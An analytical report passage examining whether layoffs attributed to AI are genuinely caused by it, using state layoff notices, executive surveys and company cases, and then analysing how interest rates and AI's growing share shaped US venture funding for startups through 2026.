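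Small layoffs don't require notice. According to Gutstein and Uddin's summary, a layoff requires notice if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the site's workforce, or at least 250 regardless of share. In July 2026, a nurses' union said a Bronx hospital had replaced 12 nurses with AI (TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026)), too few to require notice. A forty-person startup that laid off 12 people wouldn't have to file either.

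Other states are introducing similar disclosure requirements with firmer rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law on 30 September that requires notices to disclose when AI or other automation caused a mass layoff (Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026)). It starts on 1 January 2027 according to KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026), though Giella gives July. New York's legislature has gone further and passed a bill that would make larger employers report every year on AI's effect on their workforce, including posts they decided not to refill (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). In late August, the bill was waiting for the governor's signature. These reports would be a real improvement on layoff notices, which don't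 cover positions that employers leave unfilled.

### Why an employer might blame AI, or avoid blaming it

If employers publicly blame AI for a fifth of their job cuts but for none of them on a state form, at least some are choosing their explanation to suit the audience.

AI is an attractive excuse to give investors. *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026) quotes Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, calling it "the least bad reason companies can use." A company that blames falling sales may see its shares drop, and one that blames tariffs risks an attack from the White House, while one that blames AI looks modern. In a Resume.org poll of US hiring managers, nearly 60% said they emphasize AI's role in layoffs or reduced hiring because people view it more favorably than financial trouble. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles.

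Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he added that AI really is displacing some jobs (Fortune, 2026). He has an interest in both claims, because his company sells AI as a way to get more work done and suffers if the public comes to believe that AI destroys jobs.

Companies have reasons, however, not to attribute layoffs to AI when they address employees, customers and officials. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that makes software for managing layoffs, warned of "real reputational risk" in officially attributing a layoff to AI (Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025)). The remaining staff may resist the next AI tool if they think they will lose their jobs to it. Ticking the AI box on a New York WARN notice also creates a public record that unions and politicians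 can use, and it brings the company no benefit.

So AI washing would make Challenger's figures too high, and fear of bad publicity would make New York's too low. The true share of layoffs caused by AI could be anywhere between the two, or above both if many companies don't disclose AI's role in either source.

Share prices can show whether investors reward companies for attributing layoffs to AI. The usual method is to take a company's return on the day of the announcement and subtract the return expected from the market's movement that day. For example, if the shares rise 6%, the market rises 1% and the shares normally move in line with it, the unexplained return is 5%. Even a large unexplained return can have several causes. When the payments company Block announced in February 2026 that it would cut almost half its staff, and credited AI, its shares rose by more than a fifth in after-hours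 trading. But Block published its quarterly results and a higher profit forecast at the same time, and investors often welcome lower wage costs whatever the reason. Isolating the effect of mentioning AI would require comparing many such announcements with equally large cuts that companies explained in other ways.

### What executives report in surveys

Executives have less motive to impress shareholders when a survey promises confidentiality. The largest such survey, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected employment at their own firms over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. It ran from November 2025 to January 2026.

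More than 90% of the employers surveyed reported that AI had not affected employment so far, though 69% of the firms used it. On average, they expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Employees in the United States who answered the same questions expected an increase of 0.5%.

The sample is unusually good. Central banks ran three of the four surveys, and in the American one, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta verify who the respondents are and don't pay them. Yotzov and colleagues note that up to 80% of the respondents in some paid online surveys of executives may be impostors, so polls of "hiring managers" deserve some suspicion too. But even this sample is incomplete for startups. It excludes firms that did not exist yet, so it misses jobs at new companies that AI makes possible, and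 it excludes the founders of startups that have already closed.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American finance chiefs at about the same time. They got 603 responses from the regular panel of a survey that Duke University runs with two Federal Reserve banks, and 145 from other groups. The panel has about 2,500 members (Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*), so roughly a quarter answered. The median firm had 118 employees.

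After weighting the answers to resemble the whole economy, Baslandze and colleagues find that finance chiefs expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large companies expected to cut jobs and smaller ones to add a few. The executives also expected routine clerical work's share of employment to fall by more than two percentage points over three years, with technical jobs making up part of the difference.

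These small percentages are consistent with the large numbers in the news. US payrolls include roughly 160 million jobs, so 0.4% is 640,000 jobs. The 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI through November are less than 0.1%. Even if all those attributions were honest, the total would be well below what finance chiefs had predicted.

A finance chief who says AI reduced the firm's headcount by 2% is estimating how many people the firm would employ without AI, and can't estimate that any better than an economist can. Baslandze and colleagues therefore overstate what executives know when they argue that asking them directly about changes due to AI isolates its effect from everything else going on. Executives do know things that outsiders can't see, such as whether a tool was running before the cut and whether anyone mentioned it at the meeting where they made the decision.

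Another survey seems to contradict the first two. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, published in *Harvard Business Review* and summarized by Rumage, 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of what AI would do, and another 29% said they were hiring fewer people than normal. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use. The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because the 60% includes cuts of any size while the 2% includes only large ones.

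The 60% figure is still hard to reconcile with the 90% who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect. The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap, since a manager who froze hiring because of what AI might do next year could truthfully say that AI has had no effect yet. The types of firm may also differ, because the central banks' panels include many small businesses with no AI plans. Neither explanation seems enough to account for such a wide gap, and the central banks' panels deserve more weight because of how they recruit respondents. But if even a small share of the 60% answered accurately, some of AI's effect on jobs so far comes from managers' expectations and would not show up in any measure of what the tools can do.

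All three surveys also predate most of the cuts that employers have attributed to AI, so an executive who reported no effect in December 2025 may answer differently now.

### Amazon, Block, Salesforce and Klarna

**Amazon** changed its explanation for job cuts within months. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years. Amazon then cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds. After the first, in October, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed the company's culture and layers of management. *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (Trading Economics, 2026) describes the second round, of 16,000 jobs in January 2026, as a further restructuring of those layers. Amazon's New York filings are consistent with this account. Jassy could have credited automation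 for the cuts, so his denial is more believable than most. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because Amazon was spending more than $100 billion a year on data centers and other capital projects, and a smaller payroll helps pay for them.

Block, which owns Square and Cash App, is the clearest example of a company that gave AI as the main reason for layoffs. In February 2026 its co-founder Jack Dorsey told shareholders that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. He wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools had changed how many people a company needs. Block had grown from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, according to its annual reports, and after announcing the cut Dorsey acknowledged that it had over-hired during the pandemic. When Block laid off 931 people in March 2025, he had told staff that the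 aim was not to replace them with AI.

Coding agents improved a lot in the eleven months between those two statements, so Dorsey may have been right both times. But Meta had a similar history. It roughly doubled its staff between 2019 and 2022, and when it announced layoffs that November, just before ChatGPT came out, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he had wrongly expected the pandemic surge in online activity to last. If Block had made its cut in 2022, over-hiring would have seemed enough to explain it. AI may have made the cut deeper, though. Block expected to return to its size before the pandemic boom, about 6,000 people, even though its business had grown several times over since 2019.

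**Salesforce** makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. It sells customer management software, including AI agents that answer customers' questions. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it had cut its own customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because the agents now handled much of the work. The agents were already in use on Salesforce's help site, where they had held more than a million conversations with customers, and they did the same tasks as the people they replaced. This is much better evidence that AI does the work than a general statement about efficiency. But Salesforce was also advertising its own product. The company said it had moved hundreds of support workers to other departments and stopped refilling posts when people left, so the drop of about 4,000 is not the number of people who lost their jobs.

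The case closest to a startup is **Klarna**, a Swedish payments company that was still private when it began to replace staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Most of those agents worked for outside contractors, so this change is largely separate from the drop in Klarna's own headcount. Rumage reports that a hiring freeze, which the company attributed to AI, reduced Klarna's workforce by 40%.

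Klarna also had strong financial reasons to shrink. Its valuation fell from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in July 2022. It laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released, and then needed to show profits before it could list on the stock market. A hiring freeze would have made sense without any AI. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the focus on cost had lowered the quality of customer service, and Klarna began hiring people for that work again. It still expects to shrink by another third by 2030. The assistant evidently does a good deal of work that people used to do, but some of the original saving came from worse service.

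### How to check one company's claim

These cases suggest what an outsider should look up before accepting that AI took over the work of the people who left:

| What to check | Supports the claim | Points to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in use before the cut | Staff had used the system for months on the work in question | The company announced the tool along with the layoff, or later |
| Roles cut | The losses are concentrated where the tool is in use | Recruiters, managers and event planners go at the same rate |
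| Output afterwards | Fewer people handle as much work, as well as before | Backlogs and complaints grow, or the company drops products |
| Rehiring and offshoring | The posts stay empty | The same job titles return, perhaps in a cheaper country or at a contractor |
| Finances | Revenue is growing and there is plenty of cash | The company has a short runway or has just missed its targets |
| Past headcount | Staff falls well below the level before the hiring boom, relative to revenue | The cut only reverses the hiring of 2020–22 |
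| Similar firms without AI | They kept their staff | They cut about as many people |

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) offers a quick version of the first two checks: a plan that doesn't specify the work it redesigns looks a lot like plain cost cutting. Salesforce does well by that standard, and Block does less well.

The comparison with similar firms is the most informative, because it is the only one that suggests what the company would have done without AI. It is also the hardest to make, because most large technology companies now use AI. Economists make this comparison across thousands of employers, which gives more reliable answers than a single case can.

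A company can fail most of these checks even if AI caused its layoffs, because managers may have cut jobs in anticipation of AI or to pay for it. In those cases, the company's internal budget is better evidence than its output.

Most startups are private companies that don't publish their revenue, cash or headcount, and their layoffs are usually too small to require a state notice. But the date and size of their last funding round are often public. If a startup that last raised money two and a half years ago announces that AI has made a third of its staff unnecessary, the first thing to find out is how many months of cash it has left.

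## How interest rates and market cycles change the supply of venture capital

A startup with only a few months of cash left can survive if investors fund another round. Their decision depends on how well the company is doing, but also on interest rates, stock prices and how much cash venture funds have returned to their own investors. These influences work at different speeds. Stock prices react to Federal Reserve decisions within minutes, while a pension fund may take years to change how much it commits to venture capital.

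### What a distant exit is worth today

To compare a payment years from now with money today, investors discount it:

value today = future payment / (1 + r)ⁿ

Investors can estimate what a future exit is worth today by dividing its value by (1 + r)^n, where r is the yearly return they require and n is the number of years until the exit. At 10%, a $1 billion exit in eight years is worth $467 million today. At 13%, it is worth $376 million, or 19% less. The same exit in two years loses only 5%, falling from $826 million to $783 million. Higher rates should therefore hurt young companies more than companies that are about to list.

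The yield on ten-year government bonds is a better comparison for an eight-year investment than the Fed's policy rate, which is a rate for overnight loans. The policy rate rose by more than five percentage points in 2022 and 2023, while the ten-year yield rose by about three, from around 1.5% in 2021 to roughly 4.5% in the autumn of 2023. If investors want the same extra return for taking risk as before, the rate they use to value a startup also rises by about three points.

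Funding can fall by much more than 19%, though. A startup with a 5% chance of the $1 billion exit and a 95% chance of being worthless has an expected present value of $23.3 million at a 10% discount rate and $18.8 million at 13%. If it needs $20 million to reach the exit, investors should fund it at 10% and turn it down at 13%. A startup with better odds would still be funded, but at a lower valuation.

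Few seed investors calculate this precisely, because nobody knows the odds. Interest rates affect them mainly by changing what later investors, including those in the stock market, will pay for a startup.

### Pension funds, bonds and uninvested money

A pension fund that needs to earn 7% a year can't do so with government bonds that yield 1.5%, so it has to take risks. When those bonds yield 4.5%, it can take less risk. In *Interest Rates, Venture Capital, and Financial Stability*, Allen argues that this search for higher returns between 2009 and 2021 produced a bubble in venture capital, which fed a bubble in cryptocurrency and led to the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Her account is plausible, but it doesn't show how much smaller the boom would have been with higher rates.

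Falling stock prices can also force pension funds to stop making new commitments to private funds. Suppose a pension fund has $9 billion in shares and bonds and $1 billion in private funds, the 10% maximum its rules allow. If the shares and bonds lose a fifth of their value and the private funds haven't yet marked down their holdings, private funds become 12% of the total. The pension fund is then over its limit even though it hasn't bought anything.

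When investors commit less money to venture funds, startups aren't affected immediately, because venture firms still have money that investors promised them earlier, known as dry powder. According to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a joint report by a data company and the industry's trade association, US venture funds raised a record $222.4 billion in 2022. Yet venture firms chose not to spend money they had, and investment in startups fell by a third that year.

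Venture firms had several reasons to hold on to uninvested money after 2022. One, given in PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, is that a firm that has spent its fund needs to raise another, and is in a weak position if none of its companies has risen in value. Firms also expect to have to rescue companies they have already invested in, as Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* And an investor may refuse a healthy startup only because it doubts that anyone else will pay for the next round. If enough investors do this, they cause the funding shortage they feared.

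### Stock prices, exits and the return of cash

Investors price private companies partly by comparison with listed ones. If listed software companies fall from 20 times their yearly revenue to 8 times, the value of a private company with $20 million in revenue falls from about $400 million to about $160 million. Its owners will usually wait for better prices before listing. Potential buyers may also be less able to acquire it, since many pay with their own shares, which have also lost value.

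Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner, Josh Lerner and David Scharfstein studied how venture firms responded to stock market conditions between 1975 and 1998. When conditions in an industry improved, the firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investments the most, and their investments did not do significantly worse as a result. This suggests that swings in venture investment are partly a sensible response to better opportunities, not just newcomers following a trend, though the swings still hurt startups that need money during a downturn.

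Fewer exits also leave pension funds with less cash to put into new venture funds, while they must still pay older funds the money they promised earlier. Invezz's *VC investors' $200 billion hole* (2026) reports that since 2022, investors in venture funds have received almost $200 billion less than they paid in.

### What happened after earlier rate changes

The main attempt to measure the effect of interest rates on venture capital is by Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*. A simple comparison of years with high and low rates would mislead, because the Fed tends to raise rates when the economy is strong, and a strong economy is good for startups. They therefore use the part of each change in the Fed's rate that economic conditions at the time do not explain, as estimated by the economists Christina and David Romer for 1969–2007. (Their results are similar with shocks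 measured from market reactions, though those begin only in the 1990s.)

They then run a separate regression for each number of quarters *h* after the shock:

xₜ₊ₕ = α + β × shockₜ + γzₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

x is the logarithm of venture investment after inflation, and z contains recent values of investment, interest rates, output, prices, unemployment and credit conditions. β is the effect of the shock *h* quarters later. The venture data start in 1980.

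After an unexpected one-percentage-point rise in interest rates, venture investment falls by as much as 25% over the next one to three years, while companies' research spending falls by only 1–3%. The 25% is the largest effect in that period, and Ma and Zimmermann say it is imprecise because the historical data are noisy. Rate cuts have roughly the opposite effect.

Ma and Zimmermann also find that the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, is about 8% lower for three to four years after the shock, which fits the explanation based on stock prices. Investment falls in both early and late rounds. They interpret the early-stage decline as a sign that investors become less willing to take risks, since these startups often have nothing to sell yet and weak demand does not hurt them directly. However, in the discounting example, the same decline occurs even if investors are just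 as willing to take risks as before.

They also find that a tax increase worth 1% of GDP reduces venture investment by about 25%, as much as the rate shock does. Weaker demand, whatever its cause, may therefore explain much of the drop in investment. This makes the 2022 decline harder to attribute to interest rates alone, because pandemic aid to households had run out just as rates began to rise.

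### Startups from boom years fail more often

Some of the failures after a boom would probably happen even if rates never rose. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American startups that raised their first round between 1985 and 2004 until the end of 2010. They compared startups by how many others had raised a first round in the same quarter. A startup's chance of going bankrupt was 20% at the 25th percentile of funding activity and 35% at the 75th.

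Investors seem to make riskier investments in hot markets, not just worse ones. The startups from busy quarters that did reach the stock market were worth about $54 million more when they got there, for the same difference in activity, and they had more patents. The pattern also holds when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare investments by the same venture firm at different times.

New technology, rather than the supply of money, could explain why startups funded when venture activity is high are riskier, because a discovery such as the internet is risky and also attracts investors. To check, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf look at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds acquire established businesses, so the money they raise should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds tend to decide on buyouts and venture capital together, so money for one usually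 comes with money for the other. When venture activity rises for this reason, the startups funded are even riskier than in the simple comparison. The method would fail if buyout fundraising also predicted how risky new technologies would be two years later. That seems unlikely, though a general boom in confidence might link the two.

They estimate that 10% more first rounds in a quarter raises the chance of failure by about 1.4 percentage points. The number of US venture deals rose by 39% between 2020 and 2021. If first rounds rose by as much, the typical startup from 2021 would be four to five points more likely to fail than one from 2020, whatever happened to interest rates afterwards. This figure is rough because it assumes the relationship from 1985–2004 still holds.

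### Recessions and the slump of 2022–23

Howell and colleagues compared venture capital deals since 1976 with NBER's recession dates and found that early-stage deals fall by about 30% on average in recessions, while late-stage deals hardly change. In the four months after 4 March 2020, when the pandemic hit, weekly early-stage deals were 34% lower than in the five months before. That slump was short, and total investment in 2020 still exceeded 2019's.

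The decline in venture activity varies little from industry to industry. In 2020, there was no meaningful link between how far an industry's share prices fell and how much venture activity it lost. If investors were responding to worse opportunities, they should have pulled back most from the industries that the recession hurt most. Howell and colleagues take this as evidence that a shortage of capital plays a crucial role. They also cite Richard Townsend's research, which found that after the dot-com crash, venture firms with large losses in information technology were more likely to stop funding companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. Those companies lost funding because of their investors' losses elsewhere. In a revised version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, Howell and colleagues find that venture capital amplifies the ups and downs of innovation,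 especially in startup hubs, where investors in a downturn shift toward less innovative companies that are closer to making a profit.

The 30% average from past recessions is a poor guide to the slump of 2022–23, which happened without a recession and hit large rounds hardest. The number of deals fell by 21% between 2021 and 2023, while the average deal shrank from about $18 million to about $11 million. Large rounds suffered partly because many had been funded by crossover investors, such as hedge funds and mutual funds that normally buy listed shares, who can leave venture capital quickly. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) reports that their activity was still declining at the end of 2025.

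### How much higher rates can explain

US venture investment fell from $358.6 billion in 2021 to $166.2 billion in 2023. This is a drop of 54%, or about 59% after adjusting for inflation, as Ma and Zimmermann do. The Fed's rate rose by 5.25 points. If each point reduced investment by 25%, compounded, the total drop would have been 78%, which is more than the actual drop.

Both calculations are wrong because most of the increase was the Fed's normal response to inflation, which Ma and Zimmermann don't count as a shock. If one percentage point of the increase counts as a shock, their estimate implies a 25% fall; if two points do, it implies a 44% fall. Rates would then explain between two-fifths and three-quarters of the drop. But nobody has established that one or two points is the right number, and Ma and Zimmermann think the predictable part of rate changes should affect startups too.

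There are other reasons to distrust the arithmetic. The estimate comes from small, mostly temporary rate changes in decades when rates were usually well above zero and crossover investors were less important. For the Nasdaq, the arithmetic implies an 8% loss for each of 5.25 percentage points, which compounds to 35%. The index did fall by about a third in 2022, but it regained nearly all of that in 2023, although the Fed kept raising rates until July. Venture investment fell by another 30% that year.

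The choice of starting year affects the measured decline even more. In 2020, when rates were near zero from March onward, venture investment was $176.1 billion. The 2023 total was only 6% below that (about 20% after inflation), so most of the fall since 2021 reversed that single year's extraordinary rise. Low rates may have contributed to the rise, since their effect takes one to three years to build up, but the surge in demand for online services and the rush of companies going public also contributed. Ma and Zimmermann note that startups were widely considered overvalued before the downturn, and in 2023 they left open whether funding was returning to normal or entering a long slump.

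*Pricing Catastrophe* (2026) estimates how political shocks affected Israel's economy by comparing it with similar countries. Venture investment in Israel did not fall relative to investment in those countries, and the paper concludes that worldwide funding conditions, which were already tightening in 2022–23, mattered more than local events. The study has few observations after the shock, so it rules out only a dramatic local collapse. Higher interest rates could explain a worldwide decline, since central banks raised them in many countries at once, but so could falling technology shares.

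*Beyond the short run* (2025) finds that when the European Central Bank raised its rate from 0% to 4.5% in 2022–23, the firms in the study cut their spending on innovation by 20% on average, and the cuts lasted. That is over 4% for each percentage point of the increase, somewhat more than the 1–3% that Ma and Zimmermann find for research spending in the United States. The two figures measure different things in different places, but they give no reason to think that large increases reduce spending less per point than small ones. Neither figure shows how much of the fall in venture funding was due to rates.

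Higher rates were probably a major cause of the 2022–23 slump, given the timing and the size of Ma and Zimmermann's estimate, but any more exact figure for how much of the slump they caused would be a guess.

### Why rate cuts did not bring the money back

The figures from PitchBook-NVCA, in billions of dollars, show what happened to venture capital in the United States before and after the Fed began to cut rates in 2024:

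| | Fed's rate at end of period | Invested in startups | Value of exits | Raised by venture funds | Funds closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0–0.25% | 176.1 | 338.7 | 94.1 | 952 |
| 2021 | 0–0.25% | 358.6 | 865.0 | 166.7 | 1,611 |
| 2022 | 4.25–4.5% | 236.6 | 151.6 | 222.4 | 1,817 |
| 2023 | 5.25–5.5% | 166.2 | 117.1 | 111.1 | 1,444 |
| 2024 | 4.25–4.5% | 215.2 | 154.8 | 115.6 | 1,218 |
| 2025 | 3.5–3.75% | 319.2 | 284.1 | 74.9 | 907 |
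| First half of 2026 | 3.5–3.75% | 412.7 | 2,187.6 | 72.4 | 405 |

("Closed" here means that a fund has finished raising money.)

Investment in startups recovered between 2023 and 2025, but AI companies accounted for about 90% of the increase. If lower interest rates had been the main reason for the recovery, other startups should have benefited much more.

The Fed's cuts in 2024 and 2025 may also have done little for venture capital because long-term yields did not fall with the Fed's rate. In its contribution to the midyear report, J.P. Morgan expected ten-year government bonds to yield in the mid to high 4% range through the end of 2026, about the same as in the autumn of 2023. An investor discounting an exit eight years away would have had little reason to use a lower rate than before. The cuts are therefore weak evidence of how venture funding would respond if long-term rates were low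 again.

Fundraising by venture firms kept falling, and in 2025 it was a third of its 2022 peak. The decline shows up late in the data partly because PitchBook-NVCA counts all of a fund's money in the year the fund finishes raising. The median fund that closed in 2025 had taken 15 months to raise its money. The record total for 2022 therefore includes a good deal of money that investors had promised in 2021.

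The lack of exits causes a longer delay. During the boom, many unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) put off listing because private investors would pay more than the stock market. When those investors left, nobody would match the companies' valuations. PitchBook-NVCA doubt that lower interest rates would close the gap between those valuations and what buyers will pay. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026) reports that the median fund from the past decade has still paid out less than its investors put in. This is less bad than it sounds because many of these funds are young, but pension funds are still waiting for the money.

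The enormous value of exits in 2026 has not solved the problem. SpaceX's $1.7 trillion stock market listing and its $250 billion purchase of the AI company xAI make up almost nine-tenths of the total, which measures what the companies are worth, not the cash paid to investors. Venture firms that own SpaceX shares cannot sell them until a lock-up period ends, and most pension funds' venture managers own few or none.

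Fundraising has begun to rise again. Venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, well above the total for 2025, according to the third-quarter report by PitchBook-NVCA (2026). But 78% of the money went to the 6% of funds that raised $500 million or more. Only 81 venture firms closed their first fund in those nine months, compared with 479 in 2022. In the third quarter, 18 companies went public, while 992 unicorns had not yet gone public or been acquired.

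The shortage of new funds has not yet made it harder for startups in general to raise their first round. An estimated 5,674 did so in the first half of 2026, which puts the year on course for a record. Raising a second round depends much more on whether the company sells AI.

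## AI's share of venture funding and the startups that could not raise

Among American startups that raised their first round in 2025, 12.1% of AI companies had raised a second by the end of June 2026, compared with 6.9% of the others, according to PitchBook-NVCA. The gap fits the complaint that investors now fund only AI, but AI companies may also be better businesses on average, or they may spend their cash faster and raise again sooner.

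### A record total, and little change for everyone else

The table combines the funding figures from PitchBook-NVCA with PitchBook's counts of first rounds up to 2025. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| | All startups | AI | Other | AI's share | Deals (estimated) | First rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 156.3 | 38.3 | 118.0 | 25% | 14,023 | 3,911 |
| 2020 | 176.1 | 49.8 | 126.3 | 28% | 14,221 | 4,008 |
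| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 237.4 | 34% | 19,699 | 5,722 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 152.5 | 36% | 18,303 | 5,392 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 95.6 | 42% | 15,475 | 4,674 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 99.4 | 54% | 15,407 | 4,679 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 110.2 | 65% | 16,348 | 4,154 (part of the year) |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 56.8 | 86% | 9,646 | 5,674 (estimated) |

Startups outside AI raised less than half as much in 2025 as in 2021. They raised 7% less than in 2019, or about a quarter less after inflation. Their funding was lowest in 2023 and has risen slowly since.

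Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reports that US startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, with 82.7% going to AI. That left about $89 billion for other startups. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves roughly $32 billion for them in the third quarter, slightly more than their average of $28 billion a quarter in the first half, although revisions to the earlier data could account for the difference.

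Almost all of the growth since 2024 has come from rounds of $100 million or more:

| | Rounds of $100 million or more | Smaller rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 120.9 | 94.3 |
| 2025 | 213.5 | 105.7 |
| First half of 2026 | 361.3 | 51.4 |

Just twelve of the large rounds made up more than two-thirds of the total for the first half of 2026. Five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). In the second quarter, seven rounds of at least $1 billion brought in another $87.2 billion. In one of the twelve rounds, the AI company Anthropic raised $65 billion, $15 billion of which investors had promised earlier. The median seed round is $3 million, so $65 billion would pay for more than 21,000 seed rounds, more than the total number of venture deals in any year in the table.

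Most startups could therefore face a funding shortage even when total funding was at a record. More startups were also looking for money. About 11,100 raised a first round in 2021 or 2022, 40% more than in the two years before. Many of them would have needed a second round in 2023 or 2024, when there were roughly 30% fewer deals outside AI than in 2021.

The estimate of 5,674 first rounds in the first half of 2026 is probably not comparable with the earlier counts, because it would mean that first rounds made up 59% of all deals, up from 29% in 2021. PitchBook saw first rounds pick up in 2025, but these figures are not good evidence that first rounds have doubled since then.

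### Rounds that never happen

Carta sells software that tracks who owns a startup's shares, so its data include many funding rounds that never make the news. Carta's *State of Private Markets* for 2025 says that startups on its platform raised nearly $120 billion, up almost 17%. Down rounds, in which the share price is lower than in the previous round, made up less than 14% of fourth-quarter rounds, the lowest rate in three years. But the number of rounds in 2025 fell to 4,859, a six-year low and 41% below the 2021 peak, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Fundraising Rises in 2025*, which uses the same data.

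PitchBook-NVCA's estimated deal count rose by 6% in the same year. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement with Carta's count. PitchBook-NVCA adds an allowance for deals not yet discovered, while Carta may leave out young startups that raise money on contracts with no share price.

A low rate of down rounds is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks, because the rate leaves out startups that found no investor. If sixty startups raise at a higher price and ten at a lower one, the rate is 14%, whether thirty others failed to raise or none did. Some down rounds are also hard to see because their terms aren't disclosed. J.P. Morgan notes in its contribution to the midyear PitchBook-NVCA report that startups without a strong AI story or a leading position often don't disclose the terms of their rounds, and that undisclosed terms often go with lower or unchanged prices or with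 special protection for the new investors.

Data on the time between rounds have the same gap. Fenwick (2026), a law firm that works for startups, found that the median time from seed round to Series A was still long by historical standards in the first quarter of 2026. That median covers only startups that reached a Series A, so it leaves out companies that gave up before raising one.

Closures are the most direct evidence of failure. Carta counted 966 closures among its American customers in 2024, up from 769 in 2023. But 43% more startups raised a first round in 2021 than in 2020, so closures would probably have increased a few years later even if each startup's chance of failing had stayed the same. The count also excludes companies that sell themselves for very little or carry on with two founders and no staff.

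### What counts as an AI company

The split between AI and other venture funding depends on which companies are labeled AI. A PitchBook research director told Fortune (2025) that AI "is becoming part of everything." PitchBook-NVCA's list of the most valuable private companies labels as AI the payments company Stripe, the expense-management company Ramp, the note-taking app Notion and Polymarket, where people bet on news events. All four use AI, but each could describe its business without mentioning it.

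Estimates for the same year can therefore differ widely. The consulting firm Bain puts AI at just over a quarter of worldwide venture funding in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports that the share was more than half by PitchBook's definition. The difference between the two shares amounts to more than $100 billion of PitchBook's $512 billion worldwide total.

The measured fall in funding for non-AI startups also depends on which companies are labeled AI. In the United States, moving $8 billion of the 2025 total from AI to other startups, less than 4% of AI funding, would erase the fall in non-AI funding since 2019 (before adjusting for inflation). Founders have a strong incentive to label their companies as AI. In the first half of 2026, the median Series A valuation before new investment was $83 million for AI startups and $44 million for others. If a scheduling company adds a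 chatbot and calls itself an AI company, its whole round is counted as AI funding.

### A smaller market, or a shift to AI?

A startup without AI can fail to raise money because investors have less to invest overall, because they have shifted their money to AI, because AI has made its product easy to copy or obsolete, or because it last raised at a 2021 valuation it can't justify. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same company.

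Funding for AI startups and for other startups fell by similar proportions in 2022, 31% and 36%, as would be expected if the whole market was shrinking. In 2023, AI funding fell by only 16% while other funding fell by 37%. Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January may explain part of the gap, but the number of AI deals also fell less, by 5% between 2021 and 2023, compared with roughly 27% for other startups. A general contraction, to which higher interest rates probably contributed a good deal, therefore explains the 2022 figures well but the 2023 figures less well.

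To see how much of the loss came with AI's growing share, write the funding of other startups as the total multiplied by their share of it. Its change then splits into two parts:

change = (change in total × average share) + (change in share × average total)

Using averages gives the same result as the Shapley method described earlier. In billions of dollars:

| | 2021 to 2023 | 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
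| Change in funding for other startups | −141.8 | −127.2 |
| From the smaller total | −119.0 | −19.8 |
| From AI's larger share | −22.8 | −107.4 |

The smaller market accounts for 84% of non-AI startups' loss of funding if the loss is measured to 2023, but AI's larger share accounts for 84% if it is measured to 2025. Non-AI startups raised more in 2025 than in 2023, so AI can hardly have taken another $85 billion from them. The calculation wrongly assumes that the total would have been the same without AI, which is the main reason the total recovered. It also assumes that PitchBook's labels are correct and that 2021 was a normal year, and it ignores inflation.

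The extent of crowding out depends on how much of the new AI money would otherwise have gone to other startups. AI companies raised $138.4 billion more in 2025 than in 2023. If a quarter of that increase had gone to other startups instead, they would have raised about $145 billion in 2025 rather than $110 billion. They would have needed 92% of it to return to their 2021 level.

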